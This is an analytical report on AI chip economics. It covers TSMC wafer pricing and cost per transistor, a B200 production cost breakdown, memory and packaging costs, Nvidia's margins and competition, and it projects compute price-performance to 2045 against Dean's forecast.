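Foundries do not publish their prices, so all the figures below are estimates or leaks. Large customers also pay less than small ones.

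| Node | Price per wafer | Price per mm² of wafer |
|---|---|---|
| N16/N12 | $5,500–6,000 (implied) | $0.08 |
| N7 | $9,300–10,000 | $0.13–0.14 |
| N5 | $16,000–17,500 | $0.23–0.25 |
| N3 | $18,000–27,000 | $0.25–0.38 |
| N2 | about $30,000 | $0.42 |
| A16 or A14 | $45,000 (rumoured) | $0.64 |

The lower N7 price comes from a 2020 model by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which also put an N5 wafer at $16,988. SemiMedia gives $10,000 for N7, $16,000 for N5 and nearly $20,000 for N3, up from about $2,000 for a 90 nm wafer in 2004. The N12 figure assumes that an N7 wafer costs 1.69 times as much as an N12 wafer, as *Defying Moore* estimates.

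The price Apple paid per wafer rose at the same pace. *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*, from Tom's Hardware, reports the analyst Ben Bajarin's finding that Apple paid $5,000 a wafer for its A7 chip, released in 2013, and $18,000 for the A17 Pro of 2023. That is an increase of 14 per cent a year, or about 11 per cent after inflation.

The price of an N3 wafer is still uncertain, even though the node has been in production since 2022. Epoch AI uses a median of $20,000, while TrendForce cites supply chain sources who say $25,000 to $27,000. TSMC earned about $25.6 billion from 3 nm wafers in 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped about 1.19 million of them. This implies an average price of roughly $21,600, which is closer to Epoch AI's figure.

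Most reports put the price of an N2 wafer at about $30,000, but they disagree about how big an increase that is over N3. It would be 50 per cent above a $20,000 N3 wafer, 39 per cent above a $21,600 one, and only 10 to 20 per cent above the highest N3 estimates.

The evidence for the $45,000 figure is weaker still. The original report did not name the node. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* takes it to be A16, while Wccftech, citing the China Times, says A14. Both give the same amount, so they probably come from one rumour. If the figure is right and yield stays the same, an H100-sized die on that node would cost about $1,040.

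TSMC has also begun raising prices on nodes it already sells. TrendForce reported in 2025 that prices below 5 nm would rise by 5 to 10 per cent from 2026. Culpan's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported in June 2026 that the increases were broader, covering everything from 7 nm down, and again seemed to be 5 to 10 per cent.

In July, TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* described a further rise of 5 to 10 per cent in 2027, plus a surcharge of 10 to 15 per cent on orders above a customer's original forecast. By November, chip designers had heard that wafers from TSMC and other foundries would cost 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent more in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Two rises of 5 to 10 per cent would take an N5 wafer from $17,500 to between $19,300 and $21,200.

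### What the foundry pays and what it charges

Part of the increase comes from higher production costs. Newer nodes need more process steps and more EUV exposures, and High-NA will make each exposure more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at $20 billion to $30 billion. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, with 70 to 80 per cent going to advanced nodes (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

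Manufacturing abroad also raises TSMC's costs. The company, which has committed $265 billion to Arizona, expects its newer factories abroad to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later.

The rest is profit, which has grown as a share of the price. Kundojjala and colleagues report that TSMC's gross margin rose from 45.5 per cent in 2010 to about 59 per cent in 2025. If production costs had stayed the same, that would have raised prices by a third. The price Apple pays per wafer rose 3.6-fold over a similar period, so most of that increase must have come from higher production costs.

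TSMC's margin rose from 59.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If production costs had stayed the same, prices would have had to rise by 25 per cent to produce that change. The reported price increases of 5 to 10 per cent explain less than half of it. TSMC credits much of its recent improvement to fuller factories and lower costs, and exchange rates and the mix of products also matter. Its average production cost may therefore have fallen while its prices rose.

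TSMC's motives for raising prices are also mixed. CNA's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026) relays a report that the 2027 increases reflect the cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories. But Culpan says managers told TSMC's sales staff to find ways to charge more after seeing memory makers get much higher prices. TSMC calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic".

The rise in cost is clearer for N2. TSMC expects N2 to reduce its overall margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, so the node's own margin must be below the company's average of about 66 per cent. At a price of $30,000, an N2 wafer would therefore cost more than $10,000 to make. An N5 wafer sold for $17,500 in 2025, at or above that year's average margin, would have cost no more than about $7,100. On these rough figures, TSMC's cost of making a wafer has risen by over 40 per cent in two generations.

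### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

At equal yield, a new node makes transistors cheaper only if density rises by a larger percentage than the price of a wafer. Published estimates differ on how long density has been rising faster than wafer prices.

At a chip conference, Google's Milind Shah presented data showing that the cost of 100 million transistors stopped falling at 28 nm, a node that entered mass production around 2012, and was slightly higher on the newest nodes. Tom's Hardware notes that Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company working on 3D chips, had already concluded in 2014 that the cost stopped falling at 28 nm.

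The estimates in *Defying Moore* show a large fall over much of the same period. All values are relative to 12 nm.

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

By 5 nm, the cost per transistor had halved, even though wafers cost twice as much. It then almost stopped falling. TSMC's stated density gain for N3E also suggests this. N3E wafers cost 24 per cent more than 5 nm wafers and hold 1.3 times as many transistors, so each transistor costs about 4 per cent less.

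PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* doubts Shah's claim on the evidence of computer parts. Nvidia's GK104 graphics chip of 2012 had 3.5 billion transistors and its modern counterpart, AD104, has 35 billion, yet graphics cards do not cost ten times as much. Retail prices are weak evidence, since a card also includes memory, a circuit board and a cooler, but wafer prices support the objection. Both dies measure about 294 mm², so a wafer holds about the same number of each. If a 28 nm wafer cost $5,000, as Apple's did, and a 4 nm one costs $18,500, the newer die costs 3.7 times as much but has ten times the transistors, making each transistor 63 per cent cheaper. The newer wafer would have to cost $50,000 for the cost per transistor to have stayed flat.

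The two sides probably disagree because they count different things. A 28 nm wafer from a factory that has already paid for itself costs less than the same wafer did in 2012, which makes newer nodes look worse by comparison. New nodes also start with lower yields, and a chip with a lot of memory gains less from each node than one that is mostly logic. The circuits that CSET modelled cost $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm, so even before N3 a plausible set of assumptions could show no saving. Still, it is hard to get a flat cost since 28 nm from all these factors combined.

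Shah's claim fits the years since 2020 much better. The table combines TSMC's chip density figures with wafer prices of $17,500 for N5 and $21,600 for N3, and assumes that yields stay the same.

| Step | Wafer price | Chip density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | 1.23x | 1.3x | 0.95x |
| N3E to N2 | 1.39x | 1.15x | 1.21x |
| N2 to A16, if A16 costs $45,000 | 1.5x | 1.07–1.10x | 1.36–1.40x |
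| N2 to A14, if A14 costs $45,000 | 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.25x |

N2 increases transistor density by only 15 per cent, so any larger increase in wafer price raises the cost per transistor. PhoneArena sets the threshold much higher, saying that a 50 per cent price increase at N2 would be the first to raise the cost per transistor at a major node, and that one well under 50 per cent would not. At $30,000 a wafer, N2 transistors are cheaper than N3E ones only if an N3 wafer costs more than $26,000. To make transistors cheaper than N2's at that price, A14 would have to cost less than $36,000 a wafer, and A16 less than about $33,000.

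The cost trend is worse for on-chip memory (SRAM) than for the average transistor. SRAM is only slightly denser at N2 than at N5, but an N2 wafer costs 71 per cent more, so a megabyte of SRAM costs about 50 per cent more.

If transistor cost stays flat, a denser node no longer reduces the cost of the silicon needed for a given amount of computation. It can still be worth buying, because A14 uses 25 to 30 per cent less power than N2 at the same speed, and because fitting more computation into each package means spending less on the package's other parts for the same amount of computation. If the pattern that held up to 5 nm returned, much of each density gain would again reach buyers as cheaper silicon. Logic is only a small part of an AI chip's production cost, so the effect on the chip's price is limited in both cases.

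### Dean's 5 per cent

Dean assumes in his forecast that manufacturing costs will fall by about 5 per cent a year until 2045. He called this figure naive and attributed the fall to general gains in efficiency. Over twenty years, it would give 2.8 times as much silicon for the same production cost. In their earlier exchange, Nesov said that cost per unit area probably would not fall, because wafers keep getting more complicated to make.

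The record for the newest nodes clearly supports Nesov. After inflation, the price Apple paid per square millimetre rose about 11 per cent a year, whereas under Dean's assumption it would have fallen 5 per cent a year. The estimated production costs of N5 and N2 also suggest an increase, so the foundry's profit is not the only cause.

Prices on a single node give Dean more support. CSET put an N5 wafer at about $17,000 in 2020, and Epoch AI puts it at $17,500 for 2024 and 2025. Consumer prices rose about 24 per cent between 2020 and 2025, so the real price fell by roughly 17 per cent, or nearly 4 per cent a year. Both wafer prices are estimates from different sources, and a modest error in either would change the result. The price rises of 2026 and 2027 will undo part of the fall, or most of it if they are at the high end.

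But a buyer who stays on one node gets no increase in transistor density from the foundry. Dean combines the 5 per cent with density growth of 1.1x to 1.2x a year, so in his forecast a dollar of production cost buys about 16 to 26 per cent more transistors every year. Using the figures in *Defying Moore*, a dollar spent on wafers bought about 17 per cent more transistors each year between 16 nm in 2015 and N5 in 2020. From N5 to N2, it bought 2 to 3 per cent fewer each year. Adjusted for the high inflation of those years, the change becomes a gain of about 1 per cent a year, still far below Dean's forecast.

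### What could make silicon cheaper

A slower pace of new nodes could eventually lower costs. TSMC expects N2 to be a larger and longer-lasting node than N3, and A14 to last even longer. It is also converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers, which avoids buying new machines.

Running a node for longer lowers its average wafer cost because a foundry typically writes off its equipment over about five years. Suppose that factories and machines make up half the cost of a new wafer. Once the foundry has written them off, each wafer costs half as much to make. A node that runs for ten years instead of five has an average wafer cost 25 per cent lower.

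Customers benefit only if the foundry passes the saving on, and at present TSMC does not. It introduced N7 in 2018, yet N7 customers are paying more in 2026. The price increases planned for 2027 extend to the 12, 16 and 28 nm nodes. Strong demand lets a foundry charge more for wafers from old factories as well as new ones.

Competition could change this. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, TSMC faces no competition from Intel and little from Samsung at 3 to 5 nm. But Intel's 18A-P process, an improved version of 18A, may become an alternative. Kundojjala and colleagues assume a price of $18,000 a wafer, 40 per cent below the reported price of N2.

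Lower yields would shrink that advantage on large AI dies. Kundojjala and colleagues think 18A-P could yield more than 70 per cent on laptop dies of 150 to 170 mm². A yield of 70 per cent implies about 0.22 defects per cm². If N2 matches the 0.15 implied for N3, the formula predicts that about 16 per cent of Intel's H100-sized dies and 30 per cent of TSMC's would be flawless. A flawless die would then cost about $1,800 from Intel and $1,700 from TSMC. If both companies could use partly faulty dies, as in the H100 example, Intel's would cost about $620 and TSMC's $810. Intel could therefore compete for AI chips designed to tolerate defects, and its yields will probably improve.

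A rival may also prefer to raise its prices when TSMC does. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes a debate over whether the latest increases will let Intel and others adjust their own prices. Foundries have little reason to undercut each other as long as every advanced factory is full.

If demand weakened and competition pushed TSMC's gross margin from 67.7 per cent back to its 2010 level of 45.5 per cent, wafer prices would fall by 41 per cent. Together with the 25 per cent saving from using equipment for twice as long, this would give buyers about 2.25 times as much silicon per dollar. Over twenty years, that is 4 per cent a year, close to the rate Dean assumes. But both gains can happen only once, and the 4 per cent rate would hold only if new nodes stopped becoming more expensive to make.

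Cheap silicon is also hard to combine with rapid density growth. Foundries keep nodes in use longer when the successors arrive slowly or offer little, and they recover the cost of their factories when they stop replacing the equipment. A forecast of steadily falling wafer costs should therefore assume that density grows more slowly than 1.2x a year, since growth at that rate would require high spending on new factories.

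## Memory, packaging and profit margins

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, sells for $30,000 to $40,000, but its logic silicon costs only about $900. The memory costs about three times as much, and Nvidia's gross profit is several times the entire production cost.

### What a B200 costs to make

The most detailed public breakdown is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The likely range is $5,700 to $7,300. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other parts.

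| Part | Cost | Share of production cost |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Memory and dies lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

Companies negotiate most of these prices in private, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain quantity a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random. For the dies, it assumed a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield of 40 to 70 per cent, most likely 60. For the memory, it assumed $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15, which puts the cost of 192 gigabytes at $2,880.

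The packaging figure is less direct. TSMC does not publish its prices for CoWoS, the advanced packaging process it uses for AI chips. Epoch AI started from TSMC's revenue and worked down:

packaging cost per chip = advanced packaging revenue × CoWoS share × Nvidia's share ÷ Blackwell chips shipped

Nvidia takes an estimated 63 to 70 per cent of CoWoS capacity. It may account for a larger share of CoWoS revenue, because Blackwell's packages are large and complex. To allow for this, Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's capacity share by a factor between 1.0 and 1.3.

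When a finished package fails its test, nobody can recover the dies or memory inside. The good chips have to bear that cost:

loss per good chip = (memory + logic) × (1 ÷ packaging yield − 1)

With $3,800 of memory and logic in each package, a yield of 79 per cent gives the loss of $1,000 per working package shown in the table. A yield of 90 per cent would reduce the loss to $420, and a yield of 69 per cent would raise it to $1,700. Memory accounts for most of the loss, so higher memory prices would make each failed package more expensive.

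The $6,400 is the cost of making one more B200. It excludes Nvidia's spending on research and software, as well as the servers and networks that connect the chips. Nvidia needs to charge more than that to stay in business.

### Memory's growing share

Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Logic stayed at 13 or 14 per cent, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent. The rise in memory's share is probably real. Allowing only for uncertainty in memory costs, the share was 48 to 56 per cent in the first of those quarters and 60 to 67 per cent in the last. The ranges would overlap only if the errors in the cost estimates for the other components were all in the opposite direction.

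The main reason is that newer chips carry more memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the B200 has 192 and the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300, has 288. A B300 would cost roughly $8,600 to make, assuming the same prices as for the B200 but packaging that costs about a third more. Memory would account for 64 per cent of that and logic for 13 per cent, if each includes its share of the cost of packaging failures. These shares are very close to the averages for all four companies.

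The four companies' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging had been the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and HBM became the main bottleneck. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix.

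Logic wafers were easier to get than memory or packaging. The four companies used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid phone and PC makers for more. Nobody else buys much HBM or CoWoS packaging, so AI chip production could grow only as suppliers added capacity. Logic will become harder to get as Nvidia's Rubin and its competitors all move to TSMC's N3 node.

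### Memory prices since 2025

In May 2026, *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. HBM prices did not rise with them at first. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) puts the average HBM price for 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit, or about $13.40 per gigabyte, slightly below the price Epoch AI assumed for the B200's HBM.

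TrendForce expects the average HBM price to reach $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, or nearly $30 per gigabyte. Part of the increase comes from a switch to HBM4, a newer generation that will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. The rest comes from scarcity, because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM and the two compete for the same factories. Han (2026) adds in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that a growing share of the world's DRAM capacity is committed to long-term contracts.

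At the 2027 average price, the memory in a B200 would cost about $5,700. Including the higher cost of packaging failures, the chip would cost about $9,900 to make, 55 per cent more than before. The logic dies would account for only 9 per cent of that cost. The increase would cancel about eight and a half years of the 5 per cent annual savings that Dean assumes.

Chip designers can respond by fitting less memory. According to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026), they are considering HBM stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve. An eight-die stack holds a third less but costs 10 to 20 per cent more per gigabyte, because the cost of its base die is spread over less memory. The stack would still cost 20 to 27 per cent less overall. This would improve price-performance as measured by peak FLOP/s, but make the chip less useful for large models.

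Data-centre owners also buy ordinary memory and flash storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash together will account for 47 per cent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow 50 per cent in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else will fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's rapidly growing sales, so the 68 per cent may be too high.

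DRAM prices may soon rise more slowly. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026 but no more than 5 per cent a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would still be high, and they probably won't fall without new factories, weaker demand or both.

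If HBM later returned to its 2026 price, the cost of making a B200 would fall from $9,900 to about $6,000. Buyers could gain from lower profits at the memory makers as well as at Nvidia, but much of that gain would only reverse the 2027 increase.

### The third factor for one chip

A B200 has about 1,600 mm² of logic silicon that costs $900, or 14 per cent of its production cost. Production cost is 18 per cent of $35,000, the midpoint of the price range, so area per dollar is:

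1.8 mm² per dollar of silicon × 0.14 × 0.18 ≈ 0.046 mm² per dollar of price

So a dollar of the chip's price buys about a fortieth as much silicon as a dollar spent on the dies alone.

If the logic dies were free, production cost would fall by $900, or about 14 per cent. The price would also fall 14 per cent if Nvidia kept its gross margin at 82 per cent, but by less than 3 per cent if it kept the same profit in dollars.

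| Change to the B200 | Production cost | Area per dollar, same margin | Area per dollar, same profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies are free | $5,500 | 1.16x | 1.03x |
| No packages fail | $5,400 | 1.19x | 1.03x |
| HBM at the 2027 average price | $9,900 | 0.65x | 0.91x |

Selling the chip at its production cost of $6,400 would instead cut the price about 5.5-fold.

The difference between the last two columns matters most when costs rise. At a fixed gross margin of 75 per cent, each extra dollar of cost adds four dollars to the price. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia priced the ordinary memory in its GB300 systems this way. In Rubin systems, the same kind of memory comes in removable modules that Nvidia can price separately. They think Nvidia could reasonably charge a 60 per cent margin on these modules. At a cost of $10 per gigabyte, the price would then be $25,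 compared with $40 at a 75 per cent margin.

### Dean's fourfold gain

Dean expects a one-time 4x gain in area per dollar as Nvidia's margin gradually falls. Spread over twenty years, that is 4^(1/20) ≈ 1.07x a year. He also expects manufacturing costs to fall 5 per cent a year. Together, these give about 1.13x a year, which he rounds to 1.1x.

For the B200 alone, a fourfold cut would bring the price from $35,000 to $8,750. That is $2,350 above production cost, a gross margin of 27 per cent. Some computer hardware makers operate on low margins, and an industry source told Fortune that Nvidia's main worry is becoming a commodity supplier like them. But at the memory prices expected for 2027, a B200 would cost $9,900 to make, so Nvidia would lose money on each one at $8,750.

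The gain looks less attainable for Nvidia as a whole. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4 per cent a year earlier. This is lower than the B200's margin because Nvidia sells most of its chips inside boards and racks, and it probably earns less on the other parts. At 74.8 per cent, selling everything at cost would cut prices almost exactly fourfold, so Dean's 4x would leave nothing to pay for the research that a chip designer has to keep funding.

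Nvidia's accounts suggest a lower ceiling. Its revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, against about $29.2 billion in production and other direct costs and $9.2 billion in operating expenses, including research. At the same sales volume, it could cut prices about threefold before making an operating loss. If its gross margin fell to 50 per cent, prices would halve and Nvidia would still keep about a third of its revenue as operating profit. A twofold gain, or 1.03x a year, is therefore a more plausible central estimate than 4x.

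Nvidia's gross margin is about to fall. In August, TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%* reported that the company expected a margin of 71 to 72 per cent in a later quarter because of memory costs. Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, describes how Huang lowered investors' expectations for the following year to 72 to 73 per cent.

A fall in the margin from 75 to 72.5 per cent raises production cost from 25 to 27.5 per cent of the price. If the production cost itself rises by more than 10 per cent, the buyer pays more despite the lower margin. That seems likely, since TMTPost also mentions planned price increases. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the year to January 2028.

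### Can competitors bring prices down?

A large buyer can save a lot by avoiding Nvidia's margin, as Google does with its TPUs. Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which also earns a substantial profit, though much less than Nvidia. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate in *TPUv7* that owning and running a TPU v7 costs Google about 44 per cent less than a GB200. The TPU has about 10 per cent less peak speed, so Google gets about 0.9 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.6 times as much peak speed per dollar.

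Outside customers gain less because Google adds its own margin. Renting a TPU v7 can cost them up to 30 per cent less than renting a GB200, which gives them at most 1.3 times as much peak speed per dollar. The AI company Anthropic is also buying 400,000 of these chips in finished racks for about $10 billion. That is $25,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack, which is well below the price of a GB200 module alone.

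Nesov cited TPUs as an objection to Dean's gain. A buyer who has switched to TPUs already avoids much of Nvidia's margin and cannot save that money again when Nvidia cuts its prices. The average dollar spent on AI chips could still buy more as other buyers switch, but a forecast should not count both the savings from their switch and a full fall in Nvidia's margin.

Customers can sometimes get a discount just by threatening to switch suppliers. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia chips before it had installed any TPUs. They think Nvidia prefers to invest in its largest customers rather than cut prices, because a lower gross margin would alarm investors. A customer that saves 30 per cent this way gets about 1.4 times as much computing power for its money, but the saving does not lower Nvidia's gross margin. The largest buyers may therefore already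 have received part of the gain that Dean expects.

AMD sells GPUs to the same customers as Nvidia, but AMD's useful speed falls further below the advertised peak. In tests designed to maximise speed, AMD's MI300 series reached between 50 and 70 per cent of its peak, while Nvidia's Blackwell reached 70 to 80 per cent. If the figures are 55 and 75 per cent, AMD has to charge about 27 per cent less per peak FLOP/s to match Nvidia's useful speed per dollar. Some cloud companies also have a reason to avoid AMD and TPUs, because Nvidia is one of their investors.

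Amazon can also avoid paying Nvidia's margin by using its own Trainium chips. But Trainium, TPUs and AMD's GPUs all depend on TSMC's N3 wafers and on scarce memory, so none can quickly take a large share of the market. Nishball and colleagues expected demand for N3 wafers to exceed TSMC's capacity in the second half of 2026. As long as every supplier can sell all the chips it makes, none has much reason to cut prices.

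Nishball and colleagues estimated in May that Nvidia could raise the price of Rubin servers by about 40 per cent and buyers' cost per operation would still fall faster than the past trend. They suggested that Nvidia had held the price down to avoid the attention of competition authorities and to keep customers from switching to other chips.

A surplus of computing power would change this. MBI Deep Dives argues that Google could still fill its TPUs with its own work, such as search and YouTube, whereas Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs would be more exposed. Dean's forecast assumes no AGI by 2045, and a surplus is more likely in that case than if AI keeps becoming much more valuable. But Huang has pointed out that custom chips also carry high margins. Even strong competition would therefore probably leave prices well above production cost.

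### From the chip to the data centre

A buyer of AI chips also needs networks, cooling, power equipment and buildings. Nesov objected that Nvidia's margin makes up only about 25 per cent of the cost of a whole data centre. Removing a share *s* of the cost raises what each dollar buys by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

For 25 per cent, that is 1.33x.

According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Nesov, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $34 billion of that, including $22 billion for Nvidia's GPU content. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, an article The Information produced with a commercial partner, reports that Huang has also put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion.

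These figures imply a share larger than 25 per cent. At Nvidia's average gross margin of about 75 per cent, its profit on $22 billion of equipment is $16.5 billion, or 33 per cent of the data centre's $50 billion cost. Removing all this profit would give a gain of 1.5x. Dean's fourfold price cut gives the same result, since it would reduce the GPU content from $22 billion to $5.5 billion and the total cost to $33.5 billion.

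Nesov based his earlier upper limit of 60 per cent for avoidable margins on a large H100 site that cost about $49,000 per chip, including $33,800 for the chip's share of a server. He assumed that 90 per cent of the server's price was profit. If the margin were 75 per cent, profit would be 52 per cent of the site's total cost, and removing it would improve price-performance by a factor of 2.1.

The table converts each estimate into an annual factor over twenty years. The TPU rows include the cost of running the chips as well as buying them.

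| Change | What the dollar pays for | One-time gain | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 sold at production cost | Chip | 5.5x | 1.09x |
| Dean's fall in Nvidia's margin | Chip | 4x | 1.07x |
| Nvidia makes no operating profit | All Nvidia products | 3.0x | 1.06x |
| Nvidia's gross margin falls to 50% | All Nvidia products | 2.0x | 1.03x |
| Nesov's upper estimate (60% of cost) | Data centre | 2.5x | 1.05x |
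| H100 site with a 75% server margin | Data centre | 2.1x | 1.04x |
| $22 billion of GPU content sold at cost | Data centre | 1.5x | 1.02x |
| Nesov's later estimate (25% of cost) | Data centre | 1.3x | 1.01x |
| Google uses TPU v7 instead of GB200 | Owning and running | 1.6x | 1.02x |
| Outside customer rents TPU v7 | Renting | up to 1.3x | 1.01x |

If Nvidia lost its entire margin, price-performance for a whole data centre would grow 1 to 5 percentage points a year faster. The upper end depends on Nesov's deliberately high assumption about server profits, and 2 points is more realistic for current equipment.

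Nvidia also earns money on networking, which is not counted in the GPU content. Nishball and colleagues found that smaller cloud companies can pay twice as much as the largest ones for the same Nvidia switch. In their example, a 94 per cent increase in networking costs raises the cost of the whole cluster by 10 per cent. Networking is therefore about a tenth of the cluster's cost, and cheaper switches would reduce the total only slightly.

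Counting the whole data centre also makes doubling chip speed worth more than halving chip prices. If Nvidia halved the price of its GPU content, the $50 billion data centre would cost $39 billion, and each dollar would buy 1.28 times as much computing power. If Nvidia instead doubled the speed of its chips at the same price and power, each dollar would buy twice as much, because the same buildings, cooling and power equipment would support twice the computation.

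Nvidia's Rubin chip uses up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for the GB300, but delivers more than twice the performance per watt. In May, Nishball and colleagues put its capital cost at $38.1 per watt, barely above the GB300's $37.4. A dollar of capital therefore bought roughly twice as much computing power as one generation earlier, even though Nvidia's margin did not fall. Price increases announced since then will reduce that gain.

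## Projecting price-performance to 2045

Dean forecasts that a dollar will buy about 840 times as much computing power in 2045 as in 2025. It will buy about 10 times as much if foundries and designers only keep up their present pace, and about 6,000 times as much if nearly everything goes well. The computing power of a $42,000 GB300 would cost $50 in 2045 on Dean's forecast, $4,100 in the slow case and $7 in the fast one.

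### Dean's forecast step by step

Dean starts with density growth of 1.1x to 1.2x a year from conventional nodes, and the gains gradually shrink. New paradigms in computing or chipmaking might add irregular jumps. Overall, he guesses that speed per square millimetre will grow 1.25x a year, and he gives no separate figure for chip design.

Growth of 1.25x a year compounds to 87-fold over twenty years. Density growth of 1.15x a year, the middle of his range, would supply 16-fold, and design growth of 1.06x a year, the middle estimate at constant precision, would supply another 3.2-fold. New paradigms would then have to supply the remaining 1.7-fold, which might take only one successful new technology. If density grows only 1.1x a year, they would have to supply fourfold, and at TSMC's present 1.07x, sevenfold.

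Dean's total is also hard to reconcile with a slow start, because he expects progress to slow over time. AI chips are catching up with the newest nodes, which may increase their density 1.13x a year until about 2028. With another 1.06x a year from design, speed per area would grow 1.2x a year. If that lasted until 2029, speed per area would then have to grow 1.26x a year for sixteen years to reach Dean's average.

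Lower margins (1.07x a year) and cheaper manufacturing (1.05x) together multiply area per dollar by about 1.12 a year, or 1.13 if the 5 per cent is strictly a fall in cost. Dean rounds this to 1.1x, but his total of 1.4x a year fits the unrounded figure better, since 1.25 × 1.12 = 1.40 and 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375. The rounding matters over two decades, because 1.4x a year compounds to 840-fold and 1.375x to 580-fold.

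### A slow case and a fast case

The slow and fast cases in the table are this report's own calculations from the evidence on each factor. Dean's row uses the middle of his density range and counts the rest of his 1.25x as design, which here includes any new paradigms. The first four columns of figures are annual growth factors, and the last two are total gains since 2025.

| Case | Density | Design efficiency | Area per dollar | Price-performance | Gain by 2030 | Gain by 2045 |
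|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.8x | 10x |
| Dean | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 5.4x | 840x |
| Fast | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 8.8x | 6,000x |

The slow case extends TSMC's current density growth to 2045 and puts chip design just below its middle estimate. It keeps area per dollar flat, assuming that more expensive wafers and memory cancel out what buyers gain from lower margins.

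These inputs are not especially pessimistic. If research budgets stopped growing and progress became harder as quickly as recent budgets suggest, transistor density would rise only 1.9-fold in twenty years. With the low estimate of a 1.5-fold gain from chip design and no change in area per dollar, price-performance would improve less than threefold by 2045.

The slow case probably understates progress over the next few years. At Nvidia's May 2026 prices, the move from the GB300 to Rubin alone would provide the slow case's entire gain to 2030.

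The fast case requires density to rise 38-fold, reaching Veedrac's higher ceiling, which includes stacked dies. Design would have to improve 16-fold, more than double the highest estimate at constant precision, so buyers would have to accept numbers shorter than 4 bits. Area per dollar would have to rise almost tenfold, which would require two decades of falling manufacturing costs and Nvidia giving up nearly all of its margin, while foundries introduced new nodes unusually fast.

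On a log scale, density accounts for 36 per cent of the difference between the slow and fast cases, area per dollar for just under 36 per cent and design for 29 per cent. Dean's own forecast is much more sensitive to area per dollar. The next table shows his forecast with one factor replaced at a time.

| Factor replaced | Gain by 2045 with the slow value | Gain by 2045 with the fast value |
|---|---|---|
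| Density | 200x | 2,000x |
| Design efficiency | 420x | 2,600x |
| Area per dollar | 87x | 840x |

If area per dollar stays flat, Dean's projected 840-fold gain falls to 87-fold, even if he is right about everything else. He gives less evidence for growth in area per dollar than for any other factor, and he already uses the fast value for it, so actual growth is unlikely to be much higher.

### Why the factors do not vary independently

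Multiplying the three slow values together, or the three fast values, would give a very unlikely outcome if the factors were independent. For example, if each factor had a one-in-ten chance of being at or below its slow value, all three would be that low only one time in a thousand.

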